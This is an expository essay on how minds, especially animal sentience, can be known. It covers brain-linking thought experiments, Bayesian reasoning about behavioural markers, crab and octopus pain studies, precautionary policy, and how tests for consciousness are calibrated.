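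In *Amodal Mind-Perception*, Roelofs proposes a compromise between the view that we perceive other minds and the view that we infer them. Someone who looks at a coffee cup sees only its front but experiences the whole cup as being there, including the hidden back. Roelofs thinks people perceive minds in a similar way, as the hidden side of what they see in a face or hear in a voice. The processes behind this may resemble an inference, but they are too fast and automatic to count as something the person does. The proposal explains how a dog's fear can seem plainly visible and yet remain private to the dog. However, Roelofs accepts that nobody can check for a mind in the way that someone who doubts the cup has a back can turn it round.

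### "No better than the telephone"

Ayer argued that telepathy would not let anyone observe another's experience directly, because telepaths would still have only their own experiences. "In this respect telepathy is no better than the telephone," he wrote. If a telepath feels a throbbing in the jaw whenever a friend has toothache, the throbbing, like a telephone call, may be excellent evidence about the friend, but the telepath still has to infer that the friend is in pain and that the two pains are alike.

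Ayer's objection works if the telepath receives a copy. It is less clear what follows if two people can share a single experience, as two people can own one car. Some philosophers and neuroscientists think a link between brains could make this happen.

In *Mindmelding*, Hirstein (2008) claims that conscious perceptions of the world reside mainly in the temporal and parietal lobes, towards the back of the brain, while the executive processes that use them to plan and decide reside mainly in the prefrontal lobes. These executive processes also produce much of a person's sense of being a self. Bundles of millions of nerve fibres connect the two regions. Hirstein imagines branching the fibres that leave person A's temporal lobes and connecting them to person B's prefrontal lobes, matching each fibre to its nearest equivalent. Surgeons would also have to disconnect B's prefrontal lobes from B's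 own perceptions and add any connections the brain needs to bind its activity into a single experience.

B might then report having A's visual experience and finding that what A calls red looks green. Hirstein insists that A and B would both have the original experience, rather than B having a copy. If B had only a copy, A would be the better authority when they disagreed about what they were experiencing. However, B could not have the whole of A's conscious state, because that would include A's executive processes, and the result would be "me becoming you". This would remove Stein's distance between them and leave no separate observer.

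The proposal depends on A's perceptions being conscious before B's prefrontal lobes process them. If the experience arises only when the two interact, B has a new experience made partly from A's signals, and Ayer's objection applies again. Even if the perceptions are conscious on their own, B's executive processes might change how they feel. B's announcement about red and green may also be unreliable, because B would be comparing A's colour with a memory of B's own, and that memory may depend on the regions that the surgeons disconnected.

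### Replacing half a brain

In *Turing Test for Machine Consciousness and the Chaotic Spatiotemporal Fluctuation Hypothesis*, the neuroscientist Masataka Watanabe (2014) proposes a test for whether a machine is conscious, based on Roger Sperry's studies of split-brain patients. Surgeons had disconnected these patients' cerebral hemispheres to treat epilepsy, and Sperry concluded that each hemisphere had its own stream of consciousness. In an intact brain, each hemisphere handles the opposite half of the visual field, but people see a single scene. Watanabe would replace one hemisphere with an artificial one, connected to the other as the original was. The University of Tokyo's *Research and Development of Machine Consciousness* concludes that if the person then sees the half of the scene that the machine handles, visual consciousness must have arisen in the machine.

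The argument needs each hemisphere to be conscious in its own right. Otherwise the machine might process its half of the scene without experiencing anything and pass the results to the living hemisphere, which alone would experience the scene. *Split brain* (2017) casts doubt on Sperry's conclusion. Its two patients showed the standard inability to compare objects in opposite halves of the visual field. But they could respond to objects in either half with either hand or in words, which the study's title describes as "divided perception but undivided consciousness". If a divided brain can have a single consciousness, a person could see the machine's half of the scene without the machine having a consciousness of its own.

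A link meant to let one mind observe another could also merge the two. In a 2025 debate (Mind Matters, 2025), the neuroscientist Christof Koch imagined running 200 million fibres between two people's brains. He expected at first to remain Christof and to be able to say, "I see now what you're seeing." But far fewer fibres may be enough to unite two hemispheres. The corpus callosum, the main bridge between them, has about 250 million, and Fernandez (2025), in *New findings in split-brain science*, reports that a small intact section of it can be enough to keep them fully integrated.

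### Tatiana and Krista Hogan

Hirstein knew of no experiment that had joined two brains in this way, in humans or animals. But Tatiana and Krista Hogan, Canadian twins born in 2006, are joined at the head, and a band of tissue connects their thalami, the parts of the brain that relay signals from most of the senses. Their neurosurgeon called this band a thalamic bridge. The Week's *A bond like no other* describes how Krista took a drink while Tatiana, who was not looking at her, put a hand below her own breastbone and said "Whoa!"

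*A Case of Shared Consciousness* (Cochrane, 2020) collects reports about the twins from documentaries and journalists. With her own eyes covered, Tatiana could say what was in front of either of Krista's eyes, and Krista could do the same for one of Tatiana's. Each could tell when and where someone touched the other. Yet they had different personalities, and one could sleep while the other was awake. Maclean's reported in *God made it so they would never have to be alone* that when Tatiana had a seizure in 2015, Krista said she couldn't feel her sister and cried that Tatiana was dead.

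This evidence is striking but informal. Cochrane found no thorough first-hand scientific report and warned that documentaries tend to pick entertaining incidents. The accounts also differ in places. In one that Cochrane repeats, Tatiana likes ketchup and Krista tries to stop her eating it, but in the Maclean's article Krista likes ketchup. Some claims would be easy to test. The twins said they talked to each other in their heads, so Cochrane suggested asking them to agree silently on a number between one and a thousand and then say it aloud at the same moment.

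It would be much harder to find out whether Krista and Tatiana ever share a single experience. Suppose someone strokes Krista's cheek and both girls feel it. They might share one sensation, the signal might divide and produce a separate sensation in each girl, or Krista's sensation might cause a similar one in Tatiana. Matching reports are consistent with all three possibilities. Different reactions do not rule out a shared sensation, because it could be part of two different experiences. Cochrane compares this to two people sharing the sound of a D, which one hears with an F sharp, as a major third, and the other hears with an F natural, as a minor third.

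In principle, scientists could change the sensation for one twin and see whether it also changed for the other. They would have to alter the sensation without changing its context or the girl's ability to report it, and Cochrane says neuroscience is nowhere near precise enough for this.

Cochrane still thinks the twins probably share some experiences, especially pains. Cochrane argues that the brain has no single place where everything becomes conscious, so each part of an experience probably occurs where the brain processes it. Some processing of pain happens in or before the thalamus. When Tatiana feels an injury to Krista's arm, she is drawing on processing already done in Krista's brain, and copying all of it would be wasteful. On some theories, however, activity at this stage becomes conscious only through wider interactions in the brain, which the twins may not share. Cochrane replies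 that these interactions could make the content conscious without moving or copying it. This may be right, but even with an actual link between two people, it is still an inference from a disputed general account of the brain.

### Linking a person to an animal

If a person whose nervous system was linked to an injured dog's felt pain in a paw, the dog might be in pain, or the person's brain might be turning the dog's nerve signals into pain. Hirstein notes that connecting A's optic nerves to B's visual system would let B see through A's eyes. But B would see just as well if A saw nothing. Similarly, a damage sensor with no feelings could cause pain if wired to a human nerve.

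If a person linked to a dog felt nothing, that would not show that the dog felt nothing, because the link might not carry the right signals. It might also carry only part of an experience. When the Hogan twins fell while sledging and Tatiana landed on her buttock, Krista said afterwards that she had felt it but it hadn't hurt her. If a person linked to a dog reported the same, the dog might still have been hurt.

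The result would be better if the person felt pain while the areas that normally process pain were inactive in their own brain but active in the dog's. Cochrane discusses a similar case, in which both twins report seeing movement but only one twin's brain shows activity in the area that processes visual motion. Cochrane says this would strongly suggest a shared experience, though a sceptic could still argue that the experience arises only when each brain processes the signal further. In the dog's case, such a result would be impressive evidence of a kind that behaviour can't provide, but researchers would have to know which parts of the dog's brain correspond to the human ones.

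Part of Ayer's objection would remain even if the dog and the person shared a single pain. The person would feel the pain, but would have to infer from how the link worked that it was also the dog's. Other people would have even less evidence, because they would have to rely on the person's report of the experience. Anyone with a large enough computer can rerun the check on Alpöge's proof, but they could repeat this observation only by having the operation themselves.

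The bee's brain would be harder still to connect. It has about a million neurons and no cortex, so it has no temporal lobes and few obvious counterparts for human fibres. Engineers would have to decide which human sensation each of its signals should produce, so any pain the person felt would result from that choice.

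## What behavioural evidence adds to the probability that an animal feels

Nobody can yet share an animal's pain, so researchers look for markers, which are behaviours or brain features that they treat as fallible evidence of experience. A marker can be evidence of experience without being experience itself. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy makes a similar point about fever, which is evidence of influenza even though a person can have either without the other. The strength of that evidence depends on how much more common fever is among people with influenza than among people without it, and the same reasoning applies to markers.

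### Bayes' rule in odds form

Let F be the claim that an animal feels pain, and let M be the observation that it shows a certain marker. Bayes' rule says:

P(F | M) / P(not F | M) = [P(M | F) / P(M | not F)] × [P(F) / P(not F)]

The last fraction is the prior odds, which is the probability that the animal feels pain divided by the probability that it does not, before considering the marker. The fraction before it is the likelihood ratio, which is the probability of the marker if the animal feels pain divided by its probability if the animal does not. Multiplying the two gives the posterior odds, on the left, which take the marker into account. A marker with a likelihood ratio of 1 is no evidence, because an animal that felt no pain would be just as likely to show it.

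The numbers in this example are invented. Suppose someone thinks there is a 20% chance that an animal feels pain, or prior odds of 1 to 4. Suppose they then learn that the animal has three markers. Each occurs in 60% of species that feel pain and in 20% of species that do not, so each has a likelihood ratio of 3. If the markers are independent, the ratios multiply to 27. The odds become 27 to 4, and the probability rises to about 87%.

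"Independent" here means that once we know whether a species feels pain, learning that it has one marker doesn't help us predict whether it has the others. The markers may not be independent. All three might depend on a single ability, such as a good memory for places, so that species with the ability show all three and species without it show none. The second and third markers would then add no evidence to the first, and the odds would be 3 to 4, a probability of only about 43%.

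In a hypothetical group of 10,000 species, 2,000 feel pain. If the markers are independent, 432 of the species that feel pain and 64 of the others have all three. If the markers depend on one ability, the numbers are 1,200 and 1,600, so most species with all three markers do not feel pain.

A missing marker is also evidence. In this example, a species that feels pain has a 40% chance of lacking a given marker, and a species that doesn't has an 80% chance. A missing marker therefore halves the odds that the species feels pain, lowering the probability from 20% to about 11%. This is weaker evidence than finding the marker, which triples the odds. Dung (2022), in *Assessing tests of animal consciousness*, argues that failing a real test is likewise weaker evidence than passing one, because a conscious animal might fail through lack of intelligence. If nobody has looked for the marker, the odds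 don't change.

The probability that an animal feels can reach 1 only if P(M | not F) is 0, meaning that no animal without feeling could show the marker. If the odds start at 1 to 4, even a likelihood ratio of a million raises them only to 250,000 to 1. *Sentience in decapod crustaceans* (Crump, Browning and colleagues, 2022) accepts that any pattern of behaviour, cognition and brain activity could conceivably occur without sentience, and so does not expect certainty from any marker.

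Nobody has measured these ratios for a crab or an octopus, and doing so would require a way to check whether a test for feeling works. But for any experiment, we can already ask how surprising the result would be if the animal felt nothing. That depends on how well the result can be explained without feeling.

### Hermit crabs and their shells

Hermit crabs live in empty snail shells and rarely leave one without another to move into. They prefer some kinds of shell to others. Elwood and Appel (2009), in *Pain experience in hermit crabs?*, gave some crabs small electric shocks inside their shells and compared them with crabs that got no shocks. Some of the crabs were living in a preferred kind of shell and others in a less preferred one. According to Elwood (2025), in *Changing priorities about protective shelters*, the shocked crabs received ten one-second shocks of 8 volts, 20 seconds apart.

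Only shocked crabs left their shells, and fewer of them left the preferred kind. Some of those that left attacked the empty shell, as hermit crabs do when they fight over one. Most shocked crabs stayed in their shells, and Elwood and Appel then offered them a new one. These crabs were more likely than unshocked crabs to approach the new shell and move in, and they reached it sooner and probed its opening less with their claws. Elwood (2012) points out in *Evidence for pain in decapod crustaceans* that crabs usually inspect a new shell this hastily when their own is very poor.

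Other experiments found similar trade-offs. When the voltage rose with each shock, crabs in the preferred shells left them at an average of 17.7 volts, and those in the less preferred shells at about 15. In another experiment, 95% of crabs in plain water eventually left their shells, but only 41% did so when the water smelled of a predator.

A fixed reflex would not depend on the quality of the shell or the smell of the water, so Elwood concludes that the crabs were making decisions. He says this is consistent with pain but does not prove it.

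The crab's behaviour can be explained well without assuming that it feels anything. Its nervous system might track two quantities, one that rises with each shock and another that rises with the value of the shell and the danger outside. The crab would leave its shell when the first exceeded the second. If shocks also lowered the value that the nervous system assigns to the shell, the crab would be quick to accept another. A fairly simple control system could do all of this.

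Some animals and parts of animals can make simple trade-offs or learn with few neurons or no brain. Dung reports the philosopher Elizabeth Irvine's argument that the worm *C. elegans*, which has 302 neurons, makes simple trade-offs. Crump and colleagues mention that rat spinal cords disconnected from the brain are capable of simple kinds of learning. Elwood reported in a 2012 review that crabs could still learn to hold up a leg to avoid a shock after experimenters had removed their brains.

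Hermit crabs weigh up more than these examples do, and changes in their behaviour can last for a day after the shocks. That makes the explanation without feeling only slightly less likely, because a lasting change in how a crab values a shell needs only memory. The trade-off and the hasty inspection also shouldn't count as two independent markers, because a single system for valuing shells could produce both.

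### Octopuses that avoid a chamber

In 2021 the biologist Robyn Crook published an experiment on 29 pygmy octopuses, in four groups of seven or eight, using a design that pain researchers often use on rats. Each octopus first explored a tank with a spotted chamber at one end and a striped chamber at the other, and Crook recorded which it preferred. The next day she injected some of them in one arm with dilute acetic acid and confined them for 20 minutes in the chamber they had preferred. Others received only salt water. When the octopuses could choose again, more than five hours later, those given acid avoided the chamber they had initially preferred, while those given only salt water showed no significant change.

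Crook gave two of the groups the local anaesthetic lidocaine before confining them in the chamber they had originally liked less. Octopuses that had received acid earlier in the day came to prefer this chamber, but those that had received salt water did not, so lidocaine was apparently not pleasant in itself. In the 20 minutes after the acid injection, the octopuses also groomed the site with their beaks and stripped off a small patch of skin. Recordings showed that the nerves between the arm and the brain stayed active for more than half an hour after an acid injection, and that this activity stopped soon after a lidocaine injection.

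Crook concluded that octopuses feel pain, but Schnell, Browning and colleagues point out in *Sentience in Cephalopod Molluscs* that the experiment lacked a group that received acid, then salt water instead of lidocaine, and then the same confinement in the second chamber. Without that group, Crook could not show that octopuses liked the second chamber because of the relief. They may have chosen it only to stay away from the chamber where the acid had hurt or harmed them. The experiment is therefore convincing evidence that the octopuses learned to avoid a place, but weaker evidence that they valued pain relief.

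A process without feeling could explain both results. Damage signals from the arm might act as a teaching signal, lowering the value of whatever place the octopus is in while they continue. Lidocaine stops the signals in the arm, so the second chamber would not lose value in this way and might even gain value by contrast. Schnell and colleagues make the related point that an animal that seeks out a local anaesthetic wants, at a minimum, to end the processing of damage signals, while one that seeks out a drug acting on the brain may want to end the feeling of pain.

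This explanation is more demanding than the one for hermit crabs, because the octopus must link a lasting signal to a place and act on the memory hours later. It seems to need its brain for this kind of learning. *Designing Brains for Pain* describes blinded octopuses that could tell two objects apart by touch. They received food for accepting one and a mild shock for accepting the other, and soon learned to push the second away. Octopuses without the upper part of the brain kept accepting it despite the shocks. They may have stopped feeling pain, or felt it but been unable to learn from it.

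Terry Walters, a pain researcher who commented on an early draft of Crook's study, said in Scientific American's *Octopus ‘Teachers’ Demonstrate They Feel Emotional Pain* that finding out what other species try to avoid was the closest anyone could get to proving that they feel conscious pain.

### Eight criteria and their grades

Birch led a team that reviewed more than 300 studies of cephalopods (octopuses, squid, cuttlefish and nautiluses) and decapods for the British government. Birch, Burn and colleagues (2021), in *Review of the Evidence of Sentience in Cephalopod Molluscs and Decapod Crustaceans*, chose eight criteria. The first four concern the nervous system and how drugs affect it, and the rest concern behaviour. For each group of animals, they graded how confident they were that it met each criterion:

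| Criterion | Octopuses | True crabs | Hermit crabs and relatives |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Nociceptors | very high | high | high |
| 2. Brain regions that combine information from different senses | very high | very high | very high |
| 3. Connections between the nociceptors and those regions | high | low | low |
| 4. Responses to harm that painkillers, anaesthetics or similar substances change | high | very high | low |
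| 5. Trade-offs between harm and reward | medium | low | medium |
| 6. Flexible protection of an injured spot | very high | very high | high |
| 7. Learning about harm by association | very high | high | low |
| 8. Valuing pain relief when injured | high | very low | very low |

"Very high" means that the evidence leaves no reasonable doubt that the animals meet the criterion, but meeting it doesn't make it almost certain that they feel pain. A low grade means that the evidence is thin or poor, not that the animals probably fail. The team was never highly confident that a group failed a criterion, but it had picked these animals because they already seemed plausible candidates, and it suspected that jellyfish would have failed several criteria.

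Birch and colleagues then counted the criteria graded high or very high. They called the evidence for sentience "substantial" if there were three or more, "strong" if there were five or more, and "very strong" if there were seven or more. Octopuses scored seven, true crabs five, and hermit crabs and their relatives three. Penaeid prawns, a heavily farmed family, scored only one, largely because hardly anyone had studied them.

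The count is easy to follow, but it gives every criterion the same weight. The team itself says that an animal without feeling could easily have nociceptors. In a foreword to the report, the psychologist Nicola Clayton calls evidence that an injured animal values painkillers convincing in its own right. She also wonders whether some criteria tend to occur together, such as the fourth and the eighth, which both involve painkillers. If seven criteria were independent and each had a likelihood ratio of 3, meeting them all would raise a probability from 20% to 99.8%. The octopus's score doesn't justify that conclusion, because the criteria are almost certainly not independent. Crump and colleagues reduced this dependence by merging items that earlier lists had counted separately, such as taking a painkiller and accepting a disadvantage to get one.

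A single experiment can also change a verdict. Schnell, Birch and colleagues lowered the octopus's grade on the eighth criterion from high to medium because of the missing control group. In their paper's discussion, octopuses therefore meet six criteria, which would be "strong" evidence on the 2021 scale, but the abstract still lists seven criteria and "very strong" evidence.

### A cluster of abilities

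In *The Search for Invertebrate Consciousness* (2022), Birch proposes a way to learn more from markers that occur together. His facilitation hypothesis is that conscious perception of something makes a cluster of abilities easier than unconscious perception does. Candidate abilities include trace conditioning (learning that one event predicts another after a gap, such as a tone followed a second later by a puff of air), quickly reversing a learned rule, and linking information from different senses.

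Researchers would first check whether an animal has all these abilities. They would then present stimuli in ways that people can't consciously perceive, such as by flashing a picture very briefly and immediately showing another pattern. If the animal loses all these abilities together but keeps simpler kinds of learning, conscious perception may have been supporting the abilities it lost.

In the worked example, three markers counted as one because they shared a cause. The same applies to the abilities here, but the way they appear and disappear together is an additional observation with its own likelihood ratio. This pattern is evidence of experience if an animal without experience would be less likely to show it. A sceptic can reply that a brief flash gives any nervous system a weaker signal, and that animals fail harder tasks first. To answer this, researchers would have to match the tasks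 for difficulty, or weaken the signal in ways that leave people aware of it.

Dung raises a different difficulty. If people can do something both consciously and unconsciously, an animal that does it might always be doing it unconsciously. Birch claims only that consciousness helps with the abilities, not that they require it. Dung suggests treating that help as the marker of consciousness. For example, an animal might be able to learn a rule unconsciously but need consciousness to learn it quickly or reliably, so the speed or reliability would be the evidence.

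### The fish's missing cortex

People who agree on the likelihood ratios can still reach very different conclusions if they start from different priors:

| Prior probability | After evidence with a ratio of 3 | After evidence with a ratio of 27 |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 3% | 21% |
| 20% | 43% | 87% |
| 50% | 75% | 96% |

Much of the dispute about fish is about the prior probability that they feel pain. In *Why Fish Do Not Feel Pain* (2016), the neuroscientist Brian Key argued that human pain depends on the cortex, the folded outer layer of the brain. He thought the cortex could produce pain because of how its cells are arranged in layers and columns and how they connect within and between regions. Fish have no cortex, and Key found nothing in their brains with the structure he thought necessary. He concluded that fish feel no pain, however they behave when injured.

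Many scientists and philosophers replied that a structure may be necessary in humans without being necessary in every animal. Crump and colleagues make the same point about eyes, since crustaceans can see with eyes built very differently from a mammal's. Birds lack a layered cortex like ours, but few researchers now deny that they have experience. Some have questioned whether pain needs a cortex even in humans. The neuroscientist Bjorn Merker argued in 2007 that children born with almost no cortex can be conscious, since they smile, cry and show preferences.

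The example of birds does not settle the matter. *Artificial Intelligence and Metazoan Nervous Systems* describes work on pigeons and barn owls that found repeated, column-like circuits in the forebrain, with links to areas that control movement. Key could therefore accept that birds feel pain because they have something like the right structure, and still deny that fish do. The children's behaviour does not settle it either, because someone who doubts that behaviour shows experience in fish can doubt it in these children too. The stronger reply seems to be the general one, that evidence about which part of the human brain produces pain does not show what else could produce it.

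Suppose someone is 90% sure that pain needs a cortex, and would give fish a 50% chance of feeling pain if it doesn't. Their prior that fish feel pain is then 5%. Evidence with a likelihood ratio of 27 would raise it to about 59%, and would cut their confidence that pain needs a cortex to about 39%. Someone certain that pain needs a cortex would have a prior of 0, and no behaviour could change their mind. So Key's argument is a reason to demand more evidence from fish, but it makes that evidence irrelevant only for people who are certain of his premise.

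An appeal to the prior can also hide a double standard. Trout with acid in their lips rub them on gravel, and prawns with acid on an antenna groom it. Elwood thought in 2012 that the evidence for pain was about as strong in decapods as in fish, yet more people accepted it in fish. A higher prior for fish could justify this, since they are more closely related to us. But critics suggested that the prawns were merely cleaning themselves, and Elwood replied that people could say the same of rats and mice, whose grooming scientists accept as a sign of pain. His reply concerns the likelihood ratio. Anyone who accepts grooming as evidence of pain in rodents but not in prawns needs a reason to think that grooming without pain is more common in prawns.

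### Starting from the assumption that all animals are conscious

In a 2024 paper, the philosopher Kristin Andrews proposed that scientists stop asking which animals are conscious, adopt the working assumption that all of them are, and study how their experiences differ. One of her reasons is that even *C. elegans*, a very simple worm, passes several of the usual tests. Researchers who are already sure that the worm feels nothing then conclude that the tests are too easy. Irvine's argument about trade-offs follows this pattern. The reasoning is consistent with Bayes' rule, because someone with a very low prior probability that worms feel should respond partly by trusting the marker less. But the prior then determines both the conclusion about worms and which markers researchers may use on crabs.

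Scientists can adopt a working assumption because it leads to good research and drop it if it does not, whereas no evidence can lower a prior probability of 1. Researchers can therefore follow Andrews's proposal without believing that every animal feels, which would be hard to believe of sponges, since they have no nerve cells. But if they assume that every animal is conscious, they cannot compare conscious animals with animals that are not, which is one way to test whether a marker is reliable. They could still compare conscious and unconscious processing within one animal.

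### What scientists have declared

In April 2024 Andrews, Birch and the philosopher Jeff Sebo helped launch the New York Declaration on Animal Consciousness. The declaration states that there is strong scientific support for attributing conscious experience to mammals and birds, and at least a realistic possibility of it in all vertebrates and many invertebrates, including cephalopods, decapods and insects. It also states that it is irresponsible to ignore that possibility in decisions that affect these animals.

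Nearly 600 academics have signed the New York Declaration on Animal Consciousness, according to *Breaking News* (Veit, 2026). In *Why is animal consciousness controversial?*, Birch (2025) takes it as a sign that scientific opinion is moving closer to public opinion, since in his experience the public do not seriously doubt that their pets feel. The number of signatures is weaker evidence than it may seem, because most of the signatories were judging the same experiments. The declaration also gives no figure for a "realistic possibility", so someone who puts the chance that bees feel at 5% and someone who puts it at 60% could both sign.

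In a 2025 article in *Science*, Andrews, Birch and Sebo defended the method behind claims about animal experience. Scientists identify features that go with conscious processing in humans, look for them in other animals, and treat what they find as evidence that makes experience more or less probable. Andrews and colleagues do not claim that this gives proof, and they think a science of animal experience can make progress without proof.

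The neuroscientist Hakwan Lau objects that evidence of this kind often does not distinguish conscious from unconscious processing. People do many complicated things without awareness. For example, patients with blindsight, who have damage to the visual cortex, can point to objects that they say they cannot see. If people can do this without experiencing the object, an animal's skilful response to an object is weak evidence that the animal experiences it.

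Lau's objection raises P(M | not F), which brings the likelihood ratio closer to 1. The ratio would reach 1 only if animals without experience showed the markers as often as animals with it. Blindsight suggests that experience makes some difference, because patients usually respond less well to things they cannot consciously see and seldom act on them without prompting. The objection therefore seems strong against confident claims that crabs or bees feel. It is weaker against the claim that there is a realistic possibility they do, which a modest likelihood ratio can support if the prior is not tiny.

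### Acting before the evidence is conclusive

How probable sentience must be before people should act on it depends on how bad each mistake would be. Suppose that protecting an animal that feels nothing wastes C, and that failing to protect one that feels does harm H. Protection is the better choice if the probability of feeling is above C / (C + H), which is 10% if the harm is nine times the waste. Fischer, Gottlieb and colleagues (2025), in *Defending and refining the Birch et al. (2021) precautionary framework*, describe the eight criteria as a way to help decide when a risk of suffering is high enough to call for action. British law sets different standards for different purposes. The Animal Welfare Act 2006 makes it a crime to cause a protected animal unnecessary suffering, and ministers can extend it to invertebrates only if they are satisfied, on scientific evidence, that the animals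 can feel pain or suffer. Birch and colleagues advised that all cephalopods and decapods met this standard, and also recommended bringing back a ban on declawing crabs that was in force from 1986 to 2000. Parliament included both groups in the Animal Welfare (Sentience) Act 2022, which mainly requires ministers to respond to a committee's reports on how their policies affect animals, so a mistake under it would have minor consequences. As of November 2026, the 2006 Act still did not cover either group.

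In *The Edge of Sentience* (2024), Birch proposes that experts judge whether an animal is a "sentience candidate", meaning that the evidence makes its sentience a realistic possibility that it would be irresponsible to ignore. The experts need to agree only that the possibility is reasonable to take seriously, which Birch calls a meta-consensus. They can still disagree about whether the animal feels. Panels of ordinary citizens would then decide which precautions are proportionate to the risk.

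West (2026), in *Navigating the edge of sentience without a scientific meta-consensus*, objects that relying on a meta-consensus leaves important moral judgements to scientists who do not answer to the public. Calling it irresponsible to ignore a possibility already involves a judgement about how much risk is acceptable. West would replace the meta-consensus with formal expert elicitation, an established way of collecting expert opinions that makes any value judgements in them visible. This could help separate the probability that a crab feels pain from how bad it would be to get it wrong. Experts would still disagree about priors, because one who shares Key's view of the cortex will give a much lower probability than one who shares Andrews's starting point.

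As part of his method, Birch looks for policies that people with very different ethical and religious views could all accept, including some who think that animals have no moral status. John Adenitire, a legal scholar, fears that this search will lead to protection weak enough for everyone to tolerate.

On 26 November 2026, 126 academics and professionals published an open letter asking British ministers for a standing process to determine when new evidence should lead them to consider adding animals to the 2022 Act's list. The Act allows ministers to add animals, but Veit, one of the signatories, explains that no such process exists. The most pressing case is insects, which farmers already raise for food and animal feed.

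## How a test for consciousness can be checked

Any decision to add insects to the list would depend on tests, and researchers would have to show that those tests work. They normally do this by trying a test on cases whose status they already know. The makers of a pregnancy test, for example, try it on women whose ultrasound scans have shown whether they are pregnant. The test's sensitivity is the share of pregnant women who test positive, and its specificity is the share of other women who test negative. The likelihood ratio of a positive result is the sensitivity divided by the false positive rate, which is 100% minus the specificity. With a sensitivity of 95% and a specificity of 90%, the ratio is 95/10, or 9.5.

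Nobody can calculate these figures for a test of whether bees have experience. To find the specificity, researchers would need animals known to have no experience, and they would need a test that already worked to identify them. Bayne, Seth and colleagues point out in *Tests for consciousness in humans and beyond* that anyone with an independent way of telling which creatures are conscious would not need the test.

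### Unconscious and nonconscious

People are a partial exception, because they can say what they noticed and what they didn't. Many markers come from comparing these two cases. For example, people fail at trace conditioning, the learning across a gap mentioned earlier, if the first signal is masked so that they aren't aware of it. This learning therefore seems to need consciousness in people, and some researchers treat it as a marker of experience in animals.

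Browning and Veit (2020), in *The Measurement Problem of Consciousness*, argue that this step is unsafe. The experiment compares conscious with unconscious processing, but both occur in a person who has experience. A nonconscious being has no experience, and its workings may be nothing like the unconscious processing in a human brain. They compare the mistake to looking for the signs of life by studying corpses. Dead animals rot and living ones do not, but using rotting as the test for lifelessness would classify rocks as alive, because rocks do not rot.

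Markers chosen in this way could mislead in either direction. A creature with no experience might learn across a gap in some other way, even if people can do it only consciously. Conversely, some things that people do unconsciously may be possible only for a being that has experience. A driver may get home with no memory of the journey, but she had to pay attention while learning to drive. If such skills always begin with conscious practice, they are evidence of experience even when used unconsciously.

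Browning and Veit call this the indicator validity problem. Solving it would still leave the extrapolation problem. Even if a marker perfectly separated humans who have experience from humans who have none, researchers would need a reason to trust it in a crab or a machine. Arguments from shared ancestry and similar nerves are weaker for crabs than for mammals, and they do not apply to machines.

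Using many markers does not solve the first problem, because nearly all current markers depend on the same comparison in people. Browning and Veit therefore recommend combining tests that rest on different assumptions. The philosopher Matthias Michel thought in 2019 that people should remain agnostic about whether fish feel pain, but Browning and Veit reply that he underestimated what biologists can find out.

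### How thermometers improved without a true thermometer

People once had to solve a similar problem with temperature. The philosopher Hasok Chang describes how they did so in *Inventing Temperature* (2004), and Bayne and colleagues use that history as a model for tests of consciousness. A mercury thermometer with evenly spaced marks is accurate only if mercury expands evenly as it warms. Checking this requires comparing the mercury's volume with the true temperature, which takes a thermometer already known to be accurate. Alcohol thermometers that agreed with mercury ones at two fixed points disagreed with them in between, and people had no such thermometer to show which was right.

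Researchers first checked thermometers against sensation. Boiling water feels hotter than ice, and nobody would have trusted an instrument that put them in the opposite order. Once thermometers agreed with sensation in clear cases, people could use them to correct sensation in others. If you keep one hand in hot water and the other in cold, and then put both in lukewarm water, the water feels cool to the first hand and warm to the second, but a thermometer gives a single reading. People came to trust that reading over their hands.

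In the 1840s the French physicist Victor Regnault compared thermometers without assuming that any of them was right. He reasoned that if a type of thermometer measures temperature, two thermometers of that type must agree. Mercury thermometers made from different kinds of glass disagreed at high temperatures, while air thermometers containing air at different densities agreed closely. This was a good reason to prefer air thermometers, though it did not prove that they were accurate.

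Extending the scale to new temperatures was riskier. Mercury boils at about 675°F, so potters could not use mercury thermometers in their kilns. In 1782 Josiah Wedgwood proposed measuring a kiln's heat by how much a piece of clay shrank in it. He put the melting point of cast iron at nearly 18,000°F, but it is about 2,200°F. Other researchers found the error by measuring high temperatures in several different ways, which gave similar and much lower figures. Heating more pieces of the same clay would not have exposed it.

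Tests for consciousness could start from human reports, as temperature measurement started from sensation, and better tests may later correct those reports. Michel defended this kind of calibration in 2023, arguing that the sceptical arguments against it fail. His defence is compatible with his agnosticism about fish. Wedgwood's critics could use several instruments on the same furnace and check some of them against mercury at lower temperatures. Researchers can likewise check a brain measure against what people report, but fish cannot report anything, so in fish researchers can only compare the new measures with one another.

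### An index calibrated on reports

The perturbational complexity index, a measure of how the brain responds to a magnetic pulse, shows what calibration on human reports can achieve. Casali, Gosseries and colleagues (2013), in *A Theoretically Based Index of Consciousness Independent of Sensory Processing and Behavior*, started from the idea that experience requires many areas of the cortex to interact while doing different things. They calculated the index as follows:

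1. They held a magnetic coil against the head and gave a series of pulses, each of which set off activity in the cortex below.
2. They recorded the electrical response over the next 300 milliseconds with electrodes on the scalp, averaged it, and estimated which parts of the cortex it came from.
3. They drew up a grid with a row for each small part of the cortex and a column for each moment, and entered a 1 wherever the pulse had produced significant activity and a 0 everywhere else.
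4. They measured how far a computer could compress the grid.

The compression method, known as Lempel–Ziv, breaks a sequence into pieces, each of which is the shortest stretch that has not occurred before. The sequence 0101010101010101 has only three pieces, because everything after the first 0 and 1 repeats what came earlier. The sequence 0100011011001011 also has eight 1s, but it has six pieces. If c is the number of pieces in the grid and L is the number of entries, the index is:

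PCI = c × log₂L / (L × H)

H is the entropy of the grid, which depends only on the proportion of 1s. Dividing by H keeps a response from scoring highly just because it involves a lot of activity. A large random grid would score about 1.

One volunteer scored 0.51 while awake. During deep sleep, the same pulse produced only a brief response near the coil, and a stronger pulse made many areas respond in much the same way. Both grids were easy to compress, and the scores were 0.21 and 0.23. Across 52 people, the ranges were:

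| Condition | Index |
|---|---|
| Healthy and awake | 0.44–0.67 |
| Light to moderate sedation | 0.34–0.42 |
| Deep sleep or general anaesthesia | 0.12–0.31 |
| Locked-in syndrome (aware but almost completely paralysed) | 0.51–0.62 |
| Minimally conscious state (slight, inconsistent signs of awareness) | 0.32–0.49 |
| Vegetative state (awake at times, with no sign of awareness) | 0.19–0.31 |

One volunteer also scored 0.46 during the kind of sleep in which people often dream, and reported a dream on waking. The volunteer was not responding to anything at the time, so the index was apparently not just measuring responsiveness.

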